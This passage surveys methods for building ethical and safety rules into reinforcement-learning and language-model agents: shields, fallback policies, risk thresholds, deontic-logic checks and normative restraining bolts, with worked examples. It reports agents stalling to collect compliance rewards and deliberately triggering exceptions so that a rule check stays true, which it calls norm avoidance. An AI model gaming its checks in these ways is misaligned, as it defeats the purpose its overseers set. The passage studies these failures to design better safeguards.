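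Designers who also want the agent to learn the rule can block violations and penalise the attempts, both in training and in use. This design has had mixed results. It worked well for Haroon and colleagues, and feedback improved the *Snake* agents, but the added penalties led to a longer route in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds. The gain from feedback is hard to predict from one task to the next, so a designer has to measure it by testing the agent in simulation without its block.

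### When breaking the rule pays

Kushwaha and Biron report that an agent typically needs 30–60% less experience to reach a safety target with hard filters, compared with 10–25% less with penalties added to the reward. They warn against using figures from different papers to rank the methods, because the tasks, rules and measures differ too much. Nearly all the results come from games and simulators, many of them small, and several rest on five or fewer training runs.

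A more basic problem with applying these results to ethical rules is that in most of the experiments, breaking the rule also hurt the agent. The robot drowned, the car crashed and the snake lost its game. Blocking such failures lets the agent's attempt continue, so it has more chances to find the reward. This may explain much of the faster learning.

A privacy rule that keeps the delivery robot out of a private room benefits only the resident and slightly slows the robot's learning. When the robot enters the room, its attempt continues and it reaches the goal sooner. An untrained robot that chooses at random between its two routes earns its first reward after three moves on average, but it always needs four if the room is blocked. None of these experiments measured how well agents learn when the forbidden action earns more reward and harms only a bystander.

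## What happens when the facts are uncertain or nothing is permitted

If someone locks the corridor door, the delivery robot has no permitted way to reach its goal. If the check blocks entry to the private room or penalises it by more than 9, the robot waits, possibly forever. With a penalty between 1.71 and 9, it goes through the private room instead.

With a penalty in that range, the robot seems to keep the rule when it can and break it only when it must. But suppose the robot knows when the door will reopen. Each step of waiting reduces the long route's return by 10%:

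| Corridor door | Return from waiting, then taking the long route | Penalty needed to keep the robot out of the room |
|---|---|---|
| Open now | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| Opens after 1 step | 6.56 | 2.44 |
| Opens after 10 steps | 2.54 | 6.46 |
| Never opens | 0 | 9 |

A robot with a penalty of 2 goes through the room to save one step of waiting. With a penalty of 7, it waits ten steps but still goes in if the door will never open.

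Waiting may also do harm. If the parcel contains medicine and each step of waiting has a reward of −1, waiting forever has a return of −10, and only a penalty above 19 keeps the robot out. A block keeps it out however harmful the delay is.

### Fallback actions

The delivery robot can wait, but some agents reach states where no action passes the check. An action mask fails in such a state because it sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero, then divides the probabilities by their sum, which is also zero. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, therefore define a masked policy in two parts. The agent chooses among the actions that pass, and if none does, a default policy takes over. The designer has to choose the system's fallback action for such states in advance.

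A correct shield always leaves the agent a permitted action, provided the environment behaves as the shield's model assumes. If it doesn't, there may be no permitted action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) suggests using either a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. A boolean check can't identify the safest action because it returns false for all of them, so the system also needs a way to rank them, such as by the probability that each will lead to a violation.

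Stopping is a natural fallback for a slow robot in a corridor, but it is dangerous when the surroundings keep moving. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed.

Pandya and colleagues tested this with language models steering a simulated car. One of their guardrails, based on a safety classifier called LlamaGuard, could only stop the agent, and stopping ended the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails they compared, but they describe this as cheating, because a real car cannot disappear just before it crashes. The agents completed no more journeys with this guardrail than without it.

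The researchers then gave the same classifier a fallback policy that completed 82% of journeys safely when driving alone. This barely improved the results. The classifier had learned only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often handed over control when a crash was already unavoidable. A fallback works only if the check triggers it while the car is still in the viability kernel, the set of states from which a crash can be avoided.

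### Filters that relax the rule

Filters that pick the safe action closest to the proposed one get stuck when no action satisfies the safety condition, perhaps because a car's brakes are too weak. Kushwaha and Biron report that many filters avoid this deadlock with a slack variable, δ, which measures how far the action falls short of the condition. The filter may use slack but pays for it:

minimise (action − proposed action)² + k × δ²

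Suppose the agent proposes braking at 2 m/s², safety requires 8, and the brakes can manage only 6. Without slack, the filter has no solution. With slack and k = 2 or more, it brakes at 6. With k = 1, it brakes at only 5, because it gives too much weight to staying close to the proposal.

This kind of slack also weakens rules that the car could have kept. If safety requires braking at only 5, a filter with k = 1 brakes at 3.5, and even one with k = 99 brakes at 4.97. With a penalty of k × δ instead of k × δ², the filter brakes at the full 5 for any k of 6 or more.

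Kushwaha and Biron warn that engineers choose slack penalties in an ad hoc way and that slack can hide errors in the model. A safer design allows slack in the goal but not in the safety rules. In their example of a pole balancing on a cart, the goal is to move the pole towards upright, and the safety rules keep the cart on its track and the pole within a fixed angle. Only the goal has slack, so near the end of the track the filter can let the pole drift from upright briefly to keep the cart from running off. Similarly, the delivery robot could deliver a parcel late to avoid breaking a safety rule. This design doesn't help when the safety rules conflict with each other.

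### Barring actions by their risk

A shield that guards against every possible outcome may also leave an agent with no permitted action. If a drone's sensors could fail at any moment, no flight is certain to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues consider it too optimistic to ignore such failures and too pessimistic to assume that they always happen, so they recommend assigning them probabilities.

A probabilistic shield calculates the risk of each action over a fixed number of steps, h:

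risk of action a = sum over each next state s' of P(s' | s, a) × (lowest possible risk from s' over the remaining h − 1 steps)

The shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds a threshold ε. An action's risk is the probability that the agent will break the rule in the remaining steps, assuming it acts as safely as it can after that action. The program calculates risk by working backwards from the final step. A state that breaks the rule has a risk of 1, and any other state has a risk of 0 when no steps remain.

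The number of steps a shield looks ahead has to be limited because, given unlimited time, even a very rare event becomes almost certain. A shield without a limit would therefore be nearly as restrictive as one that tolerated no risk. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

One experiment tested shields with risk thresholds of 0, 3% and 5% on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package without hitting a building. In each square of the map, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The shields assessed risk over the next 20 steps. With a threshold of 0, the drone flew all the way round a building. With the other two thresholds, it could fly between the buildings but stayed slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. The drones with thresholds of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward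 than either the unshielded drone or the one with a threshold of 0, but they crashed more during training than the latter.

A threshold can be absolute, as in this experiment, or relative to the safest available action. Suppose one shield permits risks of up to 5%, and another permits any action within 5 percentage points of the safest:

| Situation | Risks of actions A, B and C | Permitted by the absolute threshold | Permitted by the relative threshold |
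|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0%, 3%, 20% | A and B | A and B |
| Dangerous | 30%, 33%, 60% | None | A and B |

Könighofer and colleagues used a relative threshold for *Snake* because it always leaves at least one action. But it doesn't cap the risk of the actions it allows, and in the dangerous situation it lets the agent choose B although A is safer. A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can also let the agent get into such a situation. The researchers recommend looking further ahead than the agent's next decision, which takes more computation.

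### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total. If an agent takes an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

To keep the total at 1%, the risk at each step would have to be about 0.01%.

A probabilistic shield can make this mistake even though it looks ahead. Könighofer and colleagues imagine an agent that makes four choices between action A, which is safe, and action B, which has a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk must not exceed 10%, so the agent may choose B only once. But the shield permits B at every step because the agent could choose A for any remaining choices. An agent that chooses B every time has a 34% chance of disaster.

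The shield could instead record that the agent has used up its allowed risk. Könighofer and colleagues decide against this because such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious. Such shields also block actions because of earlier risks that never led to harm. If the agent has chosen B once and survived, choosing it again is exactly as dangerous as it would be for an agent that had always chosen A. But a designer who promised that at most one mission in ten would end in disaster must count the earlier risks to keep that promise.

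The simplest solution, never permitting B, works here because A is always available. In other cases, this solution can leave an agent with no permitted action even though a safe enough way of acting exists.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers face the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions, which hold no matter how good the results of breaking them would be. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how such a prohibition applies to an action that might or might not break it.

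If any risk of breaking a prohibition makes an action wrong, almost every action is wrong. For example, someone who must never break a promise can't be sure that today's plans don't break one they have forgotten. If an action is wrong only when it is certain to break the prohibition, the prohibition almost never applies. The remaining option is a threshold, such as forbidding any action with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person.

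In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) raise a problem for thresholds. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The moral theory allows killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person. Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, and the theory permits a shot if that chance is below 5%. Each shot is then permitted. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so shooting both is forbidden, although neither shot affects the other.

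An absolutist could apply the threshold to the whole series of actions. Huemer replies that this would rule out almost any system of criminal justice. Suppose the threshold is a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.005%. With a risk just under 0.005% in each case, the total risk of punishing an innocent person would still pass 5% after little more than 1,000 convictions. If each jury counts only its own risks, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence may need to be 99% sure in its next case, while a new jury needs to be only 95% sure. A shield that keeps a record of averted risks is odd in the same way, because the standard it applies to an action depends on earlier cases.

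In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue that moral constraints protect individual people, so risks to different people should not be added together. Each skier then has a separate claim, and the problem does not arise. Huemer objects that an agent can satisfy a limit on the risk to each person by spreading the risk over more people. Under a 10% limit, a soldier could not shoot one man with a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but could pick one of ten million-person cities at random and destroy it. Similarly, a robot that enters one of 100 private rooms at random exposes each resident to only a 1% risk but is certain to disturb somebody.

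Another way to handle uncertainty is to forbid only what an agent intends, since an agent might be certain of its own intentions. The equivalent for a robot is to check the command instead of its outcome. A computer can determine with certainty that it has not issued the command "enter room 12". But as Huemer points out, someone can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. Similarly, the robot may be unable to determine whether room 12 is private.

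Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends thresholds and derives one from a principle that makes few assumptions. An option is irrational if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a match. Keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. The possible results, from best to worst, are:

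1. keeping a promise
2. enjoying the match with no promise broken
3. painting when you had promised nothing
4. breaking a promise

Painting leads to one of the two best results only if you promised, and going to the match does so only if you didn't. Painting is therefore the only rational choice once the chance that you promised reaches 50%.

Tarsney accepts that 50% seems far too lenient for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person, but he presents it as a minimum standard that other principles may add to. He also judges each choice separately, so shooting both skiers is permitted. If a single bullet had to hit both skiers or neither, however, the combined risk would count and the shot would be forbidden. Killing both would then be permitted only if they could be shot separately, which Tarsney admits is a drawback of his view.

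Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. A reason against an action then has half as much weight when the chance of a violation is 50% as when the violation is certain, and a penalty works the same way. Suppose a door on the short route has some chance of leading to a private room, and the penalty for entering one is 20. The short route gains the robot 1.71, so the robot uses the door if the chance is below 1.71/20, or 8.55%. Risks and benefits both add up over a series of trips, so acceptable trips can't combine into an unacceptable series. But if the parcel is worth 100 instead of 10, the robot uses the door even when the chance is 85%, and an absolutist would say that such a robot has no prohibition at all.

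### When the check is mistaken

These calculations all depend on describing the situation correctly. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a drone out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. If the delivery robot's map marks the wrong door as private, the check returns true even when the robot enters a resident's bedroom.

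Even a good perception system can lead a check to permit a dangerous action if it passes on only its best guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells Jackson's example of a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which. She should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. If B were slightly more likely than C to be the cure, a check that tested only the most likely state of the world would let her prescribe B.

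A check that learns from experience can't block a mistake until it has happened once. Shperberg and colleagues' method stores every catastrophic action in a table, with the state in which it happened, and blocks it from then on. If the agent identifies its mistakes correctly, the table never blocks a harmless action and no mistake happens twice. Several agents can share one table, so they all learn from each accident. Even so, in a building with 40 private rooms, robots with no map could enter all 40 before the table was complete.

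A classifier trained on the same records can recognise dangers that are not in them, but it may also block harmless actions or let the agent repeat a known mistake. Shperberg and colleagues suggest using the classifier together with the records. They add that the action just before an accident may not be the one to record, because the accident may have become unavoidable much earlier. Their method assumes that another source, such as a simulator or a human investigator, identifies the real cause.

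In ReGuard, Pandya and colleagues' own guardrail, the designer defines a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the amount left in a budget. For each proposed action, a small language model is trained to estimate the lowest margin the agent will reach if it then acts as safely as it can. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate. The same training therefore produces both the check and its fallback.

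One test used a shopping cart with seven items, a budget of $50 and time to remove only five of them. An agent without a guardrail removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After the third removal, the cheapest two items left cost $50.99 together, so the agent could no longer meet the budget, although it had not yet bought anything. Its final bill was $118.98. ReGuard kept the two items that cost $40.94 together. Over eight carts, ReGuard met the budget in seven and the unguarded agent in five. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also met it in seven when simply asked to.

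In the driving test, ReGuard completed 77% of journeys and failed on 19%. A version given the car's exact position completed 85% and failed on 13%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, completed 40%. ReGuard hardly ever blocked a harmless action, but it detected only 56% of the actions that led to situations its fallback could not recover from, overestimating its ability to rescue the car.

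Sometimes the fallback can only be advice. In another test, ReGuard warned a simulated human driver, played by a language model, and the failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the rate fell less, from 68% to 57%.

Raising the required margin above zero would make ReGuard intervene earlier but block more harmless actions. Its training also requires a simulator that reliably shows the harm each action leads to, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agents don't have one. A program can easily calculate the total cost of a shopping cart, but simulating whether a resident would mind a robot coming in is much harder.

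## Whether an ethical norm can be written as a true-or-false check

A robot that could detect whether a resident minds a visit would still need a rule for acting on that information. The delivery robot's rule has been simple so far because the robot is either in the private room or outside it. But most ethical and legal rules have conditions and exceptions, and some conflict with each other.

A serious objection to boolean checks comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A norm such as "you must close the door" is neither true nor false, because it describes how things ought to be, unlike "the door is open", which is true or false. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by two researchers at TU Wien, argues that this difference causes trouble even with ordinary driving rules.

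### Losing the ten metres

The article gives two rules for a self-driving car:

1. Always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind.
2. If the vehicle behind is less than 10 metres away, slow down to leave more space in front.

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only once another duty has been broken. A designer might join the two rules into one formula in temporal logic, where G means "at every step":

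G(front ≥ 10 ∧ rear ≥ 10) ∧ G(rear < 10 → slow down)

The second half of this formula has no effect. If the car always keeps its distance, the condition "rear < 10" is never met, so the second half is automatically true. If the car ever fails to keep its distance, the first half is false, which makes the whole formula false whatever the car does next.

Suppose a van closes to 6 metres behind the car:

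| Action | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Both rules joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | False | True | False |
| Keep the same speed | False | False | False |

The joint check fails for both actions, so it gives the car no guidance when the second rule matters. Choosing the action that comes closest to satisfying the first rule would be worse than having no guidance, because the car would speed up to get away from the van.

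Forrester's paradox is an older example of the same difficulty from philosophy. Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Suppose Smith murders Jones. The sensible conclusion is that he should do it gently. But in standard deontic logic, a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever that thing entails. Murdering gently entails murdering, so Smith would have a duty to murder Jones.

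In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler accept that no formula of temporal logic faithfully represents an obligation, and that any language for conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations has to tolerate some violations. They solve this by writing a formula for the violation instead of the norm. For example, "you must close the door" has no truth value, so the formula would instead express "the robot left the door open when it had a duty to close it", which is either true or false.

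### Norms as violation conditions

Many of the complications fit into a violation condition without much difficulty:

| Kind of norm | Example for the delivery robot | The robot violates it when |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional duty | If a resident is asleep, keep quiet | A resident is asleep and the robot makes a noise |
| Prohibition with an exception | Stay out of the room unless the resident calls | The robot is in the room and the resident has not called |
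| Duty to maintain something until a deadline | After a request for quiet, keep quiet until 6 p.m. | The robot makes a noise between the request and 6 p.m. |
| Duty to achieve something before a deadline | After collecting a parcel, deliver it before noon | Noon arrives and the robot still has the parcel |

A small automaton can track each condition, as it did for the water tank's valve. Conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations need one check per norm and a way to compare actions that fail different checks. In the driving example, keeping the same speed breaks two rules and slowing down breaks one, so even just counting the broken rules gives the right answer.

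Other norms apply to an agent's overall behaviour rather than to individual steps. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) imagine a home-care robot that should serve breakfast after the shower on most days. No single breakfast can violate this norm, so they test the agent's whole policy against conditions such as "with probability at least 0.5, the agent reaches its goal and avoids the pit", which a policy either meets or fails. Their algorithm searches for a high-return policy among those that meet the condition, but it may miss the best one and does not yet handle conflicts between norms.

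### A theorem prover that filters actions

Another reply is to let a computer reason about the norms while the agent is running. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced a program that does this for an agent that has already learned its task. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, then tested it on a wider range of norms. At each step, the supervisor does the following:

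1. It translates the agent's situation into a list of facts.
2. It adds the norms, together with rules about what counts as what.
3. A theorem prover, which is a program that derives conclusions from premises, works out which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor passes the remaining actions to the agent's policy, which picks the one with the highest expected return.
5. If no action remains, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and passes on those with the highest score.

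The prover uses a defeasible logic, in which an exception or a higher-priority rule can overturn a conclusion. A permission cancels a prohibition in particular circumstances.

The test environment was the arcade game *Pac-Man*. The player earns 10 points for each food pellet eaten and 500 points for eating them all. The player normally loses the game by touching one of the two ghosts. But eating a "power pellet" scares the ghosts for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. "Vegan" Pac-Man must not eat either ghost, and "vegetarian" Pac-Man must not eat the blue one.

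The agent can only stop or move north, south, east or west, but a norm about eating ghosts does not mention directions. The researchers therefore added rules such as "moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach to the north". They cautiously counted any move that could lead to eating a ghost as eating one.

Each row below gives averages over 1,000 games:

| Norms | Games won | Score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
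|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, and never enter a power pellet's square | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, and stay out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts eaten by about 98%, with almost no effect on how often the agent won. The prover needed about a millisecond per decision. The supervisor also recorded each violation, and nearly all of them happened when the agent was in a passage with a scared ghost on either side, where every action risked eating one.

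The supervisor let the agent walk into these traps because it checks one action at a time. A shield would have looked for the last point where the agent could still avoid the trap. The researchers instead added a norm against eating power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. This eliminated the violations, but the agent lost most of its games. Its policy had been trained without the new norm and kept recommending moves that the supervisor blocked. The next best action was sometimes to stop, so the agent could stand still until a ghost ate it. The last norm in the table also put some food out of reach, which made winning impossible.

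In an earlier batch of 100 games, a less trained vegetarian agent ate a blue ghost without breaking any rule. The agent and the ghost entered a power pellet's square at the same moment, and the game made the ghost scared before determining which one ate the other. The supervisor had approved the move based on the facts available when the agent chose it.

To test a contrary-to-duty obligation, Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They applied it to a recorded situation in which every action risked eating a ghost. The supervisor now recommended only stopping, because moving east or west would break two rules instead of one. The joint formula for the driving rules could not produce this behaviour. However, the supervisor chooses by counting violations, which treats all norms as equally important, so one murder would rank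 as better than two broken promises.

### Why rewarding compliance can teach an agent to stall

Designers can also build norms into an agent's training. In 2019 Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed the restraining bolt, which pairs each rule with a reward the agent receives for satisfying it.

The conditional rule "If pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is logically true whenever there are no pedestrians, as AIhub explains. A car rewarded each time the rule is true can therefore earn rewards indefinitely by staying away from pedestrians and never finishing its journey. The researchers call this procrastination, and they found situations in which no choice of rewards prevents it without also making the agent ignore the norm.

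The delivery robot can show how this happens. Suppose it is one move from its goal and a resident is in the way. The robot must give way if someone is in front of it. An on-time delivery is worth 12, and giving way makes the robot one step late, which reduces the reward to 10. The run ends when the robot delivers the parcel. The designer can either add a bonus b for every step on which the rule is true or subtract a penalty p for a violation:

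| Behaviour | Return with the bonus | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Push past the resident | 12 | 12 − p |
| Give way, then deliver | 9 + 1.9b | 9 |
| Give way, then never deliver | 10b | 0 |

Giving way is better than pushing past only if the bonus b is above 1.58, and delivering is better than stalling only if b is below 1.11, so no bonus meets both conditions. But any penalty above 3 makes the robot give way and then deliver.

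The Vienna researchers therefore replaced the rewards with penalties and called the new method "normative restraining bolts". Each norm has its own violation condition and penalty. After a violation, the automaton that tracks the norm resets so that it can detect the next violation. For a continuing duty, such as keeping a distance, the agent receives the penalty again at every step until it complies.

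Separate penalties also solve the driving problem. Suppose the car loses 5 points for each step when it is too close to another vehicle and 2 points for each step when it should slow down but doesn't. Once the van is 6 metres behind, the car loses 5 points whatever it does, but it can still avoid losing another 2 by slowing down.

### Ranking the norms

The ordered version of the bolt lets the designer rank the norms instead of choosing the penalties. An algorithm then computes penalties that make the agent respect the ranking, using the same kind of calculation that found the ethical weight for the litter game. The researchers prove that an agent that learns the best policy will violate the norms as little as possible, with priority for the highest-ranked ones. Their paper won a distinguished paper award at the 2025 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence.

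In one test, an agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. The agent could not leave its starting point without crossing a dangerous area, so it crossed one. Later it could have collected more resources by crossing another, but it took the safe path.

This kind of strict ranking is called lexicographic, because it works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares its options on the highest-ranked norm. It uses the second norm only to choose between options that tie on the first, and its ordinary reward only if they tie on every norm.

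This can have absurd results when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Any journey carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage. The figures below are invented, and add a second norm against arriving late:

| Policy | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Late arrivals per 1,000 trips | Reward, as a share of the maximum | Score with b = 10 |
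|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Drive carefully | 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 109.7 |
| Drive fast | 20 | 20 | 1 | 108.8 |

The strict ranking picks the garage because 0 collisions is less than 1, and it never gets as far as the late arrivals. The paper's alternative is a weakened ranking, which produces the scores in the last column:

score = reward share + b × (share of trips on time) + b² × (share of trips without a collision)

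A larger b brings the result closer to a strict ranking. With these figures, careful driving has the highest score for any b between about 6 and 900. Above that range the car stays in the garage, and below it the car drives fast.

The formula also makes one collision as bad as b late arrivals. At b = 10, it would have the car accept an extra collision to prevent 11 late arrivals, which hardly anyone would endorse. Weakening the ranking brings back the trade-offs that ranking was supposed to avoid, and the designer again has to choose an exchange rate, now a single number for all the norms.

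### Learning to break one rule properly

Computing exact penalties for the ordered bolt took up to 256 gigabytes of memory for just two norms in a small environment, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for good penalties by trial and error. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained agents with each, and kept the combination that scored highest on the weakened ranking.

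The researchers tested the method on *Pac-Man* in a smaller maze, with norms that conflict. "Hungry" Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. A hungry vegan Pac-Man has to break either this norm or the norm against eating ghosts. The researchers ranked hunger higher, so the best result is to eat exactly one ghost per game. In another version, Pac-Man must also give up a turn after eating a ghost, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

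The results below are for agents trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, and are averages over 20 agents that each played 10,000 games. The first row counts how often agents trained without norms would have broken them:

| Norms in training | Games without a ghost eaten in time | Breaches of the vegan norm per game | Missed pauses per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
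| Vegan | – | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| Hungry and vegan | 3.6% | 1.03 | – | 82% |
| Hungry and vegan, with a pause after eating | 3.3% | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

The agents ate about one ghost per game, almost always in time, and hardly ever forgot to pause. This is strong evidence that a set of boolean checks can represent both a conflict and a contrary-to-duty obligation. The vegan agents also had far fewer violations than those under the theorem prover, which ate about 0.04 ghosts per game even though they played in a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid. The agents and learning programs also differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that an agent penalised during training can learn to stay out of traps.

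The method was less reliable in other setups. With another standard algorithm, DQN, the hungry vegan agents missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. When agents learned from images of the screen, training failed for every combination of conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues blame the delay between the agent's decision not to eat a ghost and the penalty for missing the deadline.

They also measured the effect of the ranking with two norms, that the agent had to eat a ghost in time and that it should not eat a blue one. Raising b slightly improved compliance with the first norm but made compliance with the second much worse. This is a milder form of the garage problem, and it happened in a simple game with only two norms.

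### Reasoning first and checking last

Some designs keep the reasoning about norms separate from the final check. SLEEC@run.time, the enforcement software of De Sanctis and colleagues, turns each "if, then, unless" rule into a set of conditions, only one of which can be true at a time. Their rule for exercise sessions has three exceptions. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks the patient for instructions on a screen. If the exercises have caused the patient a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

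Each exception in the translated rule applies only if all the earlier ones do:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Show the next exercise |
| Yes | No | Either | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

A patient who finishes the set and then reports a painful knee therefore gets the next exercise, while one who stops early because of the pain gets encouragement first. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not mistake a lack of motivation for an injury. They say the robot's ordinary program should handle severe physical problems, rather than the ethical rules.

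The software still passes its tests in cases like these, because the written rule prescribes those responses. It is also fast, averaging 76 milliseconds, less than 2 of which are spent evaluating the rules. People do the difficult part, choosing the order of the exceptions, before the robot is switched on.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, proposes a design that can revise its norms after deployment. In GRACE, a moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the original agent chooses a specific action, and a guard blocks that action if it is not of a permissible type. A moral adviser, such as a human overseer or a committee, corrects the system by saying what it should have done and why.

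The moral module reasons with defaults, which are rules that link a fact to an action it supports, and with priorities between them. In the paper's main example, an AI therapy assistant starts with one default to protect sensitive data and another, with higher priority, to follow the patient's wishes. A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the module's output is to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds reporting such a risk as a third default, with priority over protecting data.

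Suppose the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The module now contains a reason to report the risk and a reason to respect the patient's wish, but no priority between them. It classifies both responses as permissible and leaves the choice to the original agent, which may be a language model. If the agent chooses to call, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

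The guard's check is simple and useful, but the model makes the most important decision in this case, which is whether to call at all. GRACE was meant to take moral reasoning out of an opaque model. The adviser can add a priority afterwards, which would settle later cases of the same kind. Jahn and colleagues have built proof-of-concept versions for reinforcement learning and for language models, but have not yet measured how well the full design works.

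SLEEC@run.time always gives an answer because the order of the exceptions settles every case in advance. GRACE can leave a conflict unresolved. This is more accurate when nobody has decided how to resolve it, but GRACE's guard then cannot prevent the worse choice.

### Meeting the wording and defeating the purpose

An agent can also exploit an exception. Suppose the delivery robot must stay out of the private room unless the corridor is blocked, and it can block the corridor by closing a door. Closing the door takes one move and the short route takes two more, so the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, compared with 7.29 for the long route. The robot therefore closes the door and goes through the room, and the check is true at every step. Neither blocking nor penalising prevents this, however large the penalty, because both respond only when the check is false.

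Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes norm avoidance, in which an agent formally adheres to a norm but defeats its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. Some people did this during the COVID-19 lockdowns by adopting dogs, partly because dog owners could go outside. Another example is an automated tram that is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, then speeds because it is late.

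The experiments with the theorem prover showed a possible early sign of this problem. In one version, Pac-Man had to be vegan until its first violation, after which it could eat any ghost. Over 1,000 games it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards taught the agent to get into situations where it could not avoid the first violation. But the ordinary vegan agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, and an increase from 43 violations to 55 is small enough to be chance.

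Alcaraz defines norm avoidance by why the exception arose and what else the agent could have done. An exception excuses the agent if outside events caused it and no compliant route to the goal remains. It also excuses the agent if the agent caused it while pursuing another legitimate goal that could not be reached without causing the exception. Otherwise, using the exception is norm avoidance.

To apply this definition, the agent learns to predict whether each action will lead to an exception. The agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some alternative would have. The delivery robot is responsible when it closes the door, because it could have gone down the corridor instead, but not when a caretaker closes it.

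The thesis compares three methods, all of which use strict rankings, with an agent that only maximises reward. The tests are six small decision problems with predictable outcomes:

| Method | What the agent considers, in order | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward | 1 |
| Lex | Violations; use of exceptions it caused; reward | 4 |
| Lex-C | Violations; use of exceptions it caused; goals reached; any departure from the norm; reward | 5 |
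| Lex-O | The same as Lex-C, but excusing exceptions it caused while pursuing another goal | 6 |

Lex fails when the road is blocked and a car could either drive on the pavement or take a detour. The car did not cause the blockage, so Lex permits it to use the pavement, whereas Lex-C selects the detour.

Lex-C and Lex-O differ in a problem about energy. A household may buy extra power from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. It uses less because it gives some to its neighbours, and it could then profit by buying cheap grid power to store. Lex-O lets it both give power away and buy power to store, which Alcaraz considers correct. He accepts that some people will disagree and says they can use Lex-C. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because it is about whether someone may profit from the side effects of a good deed.

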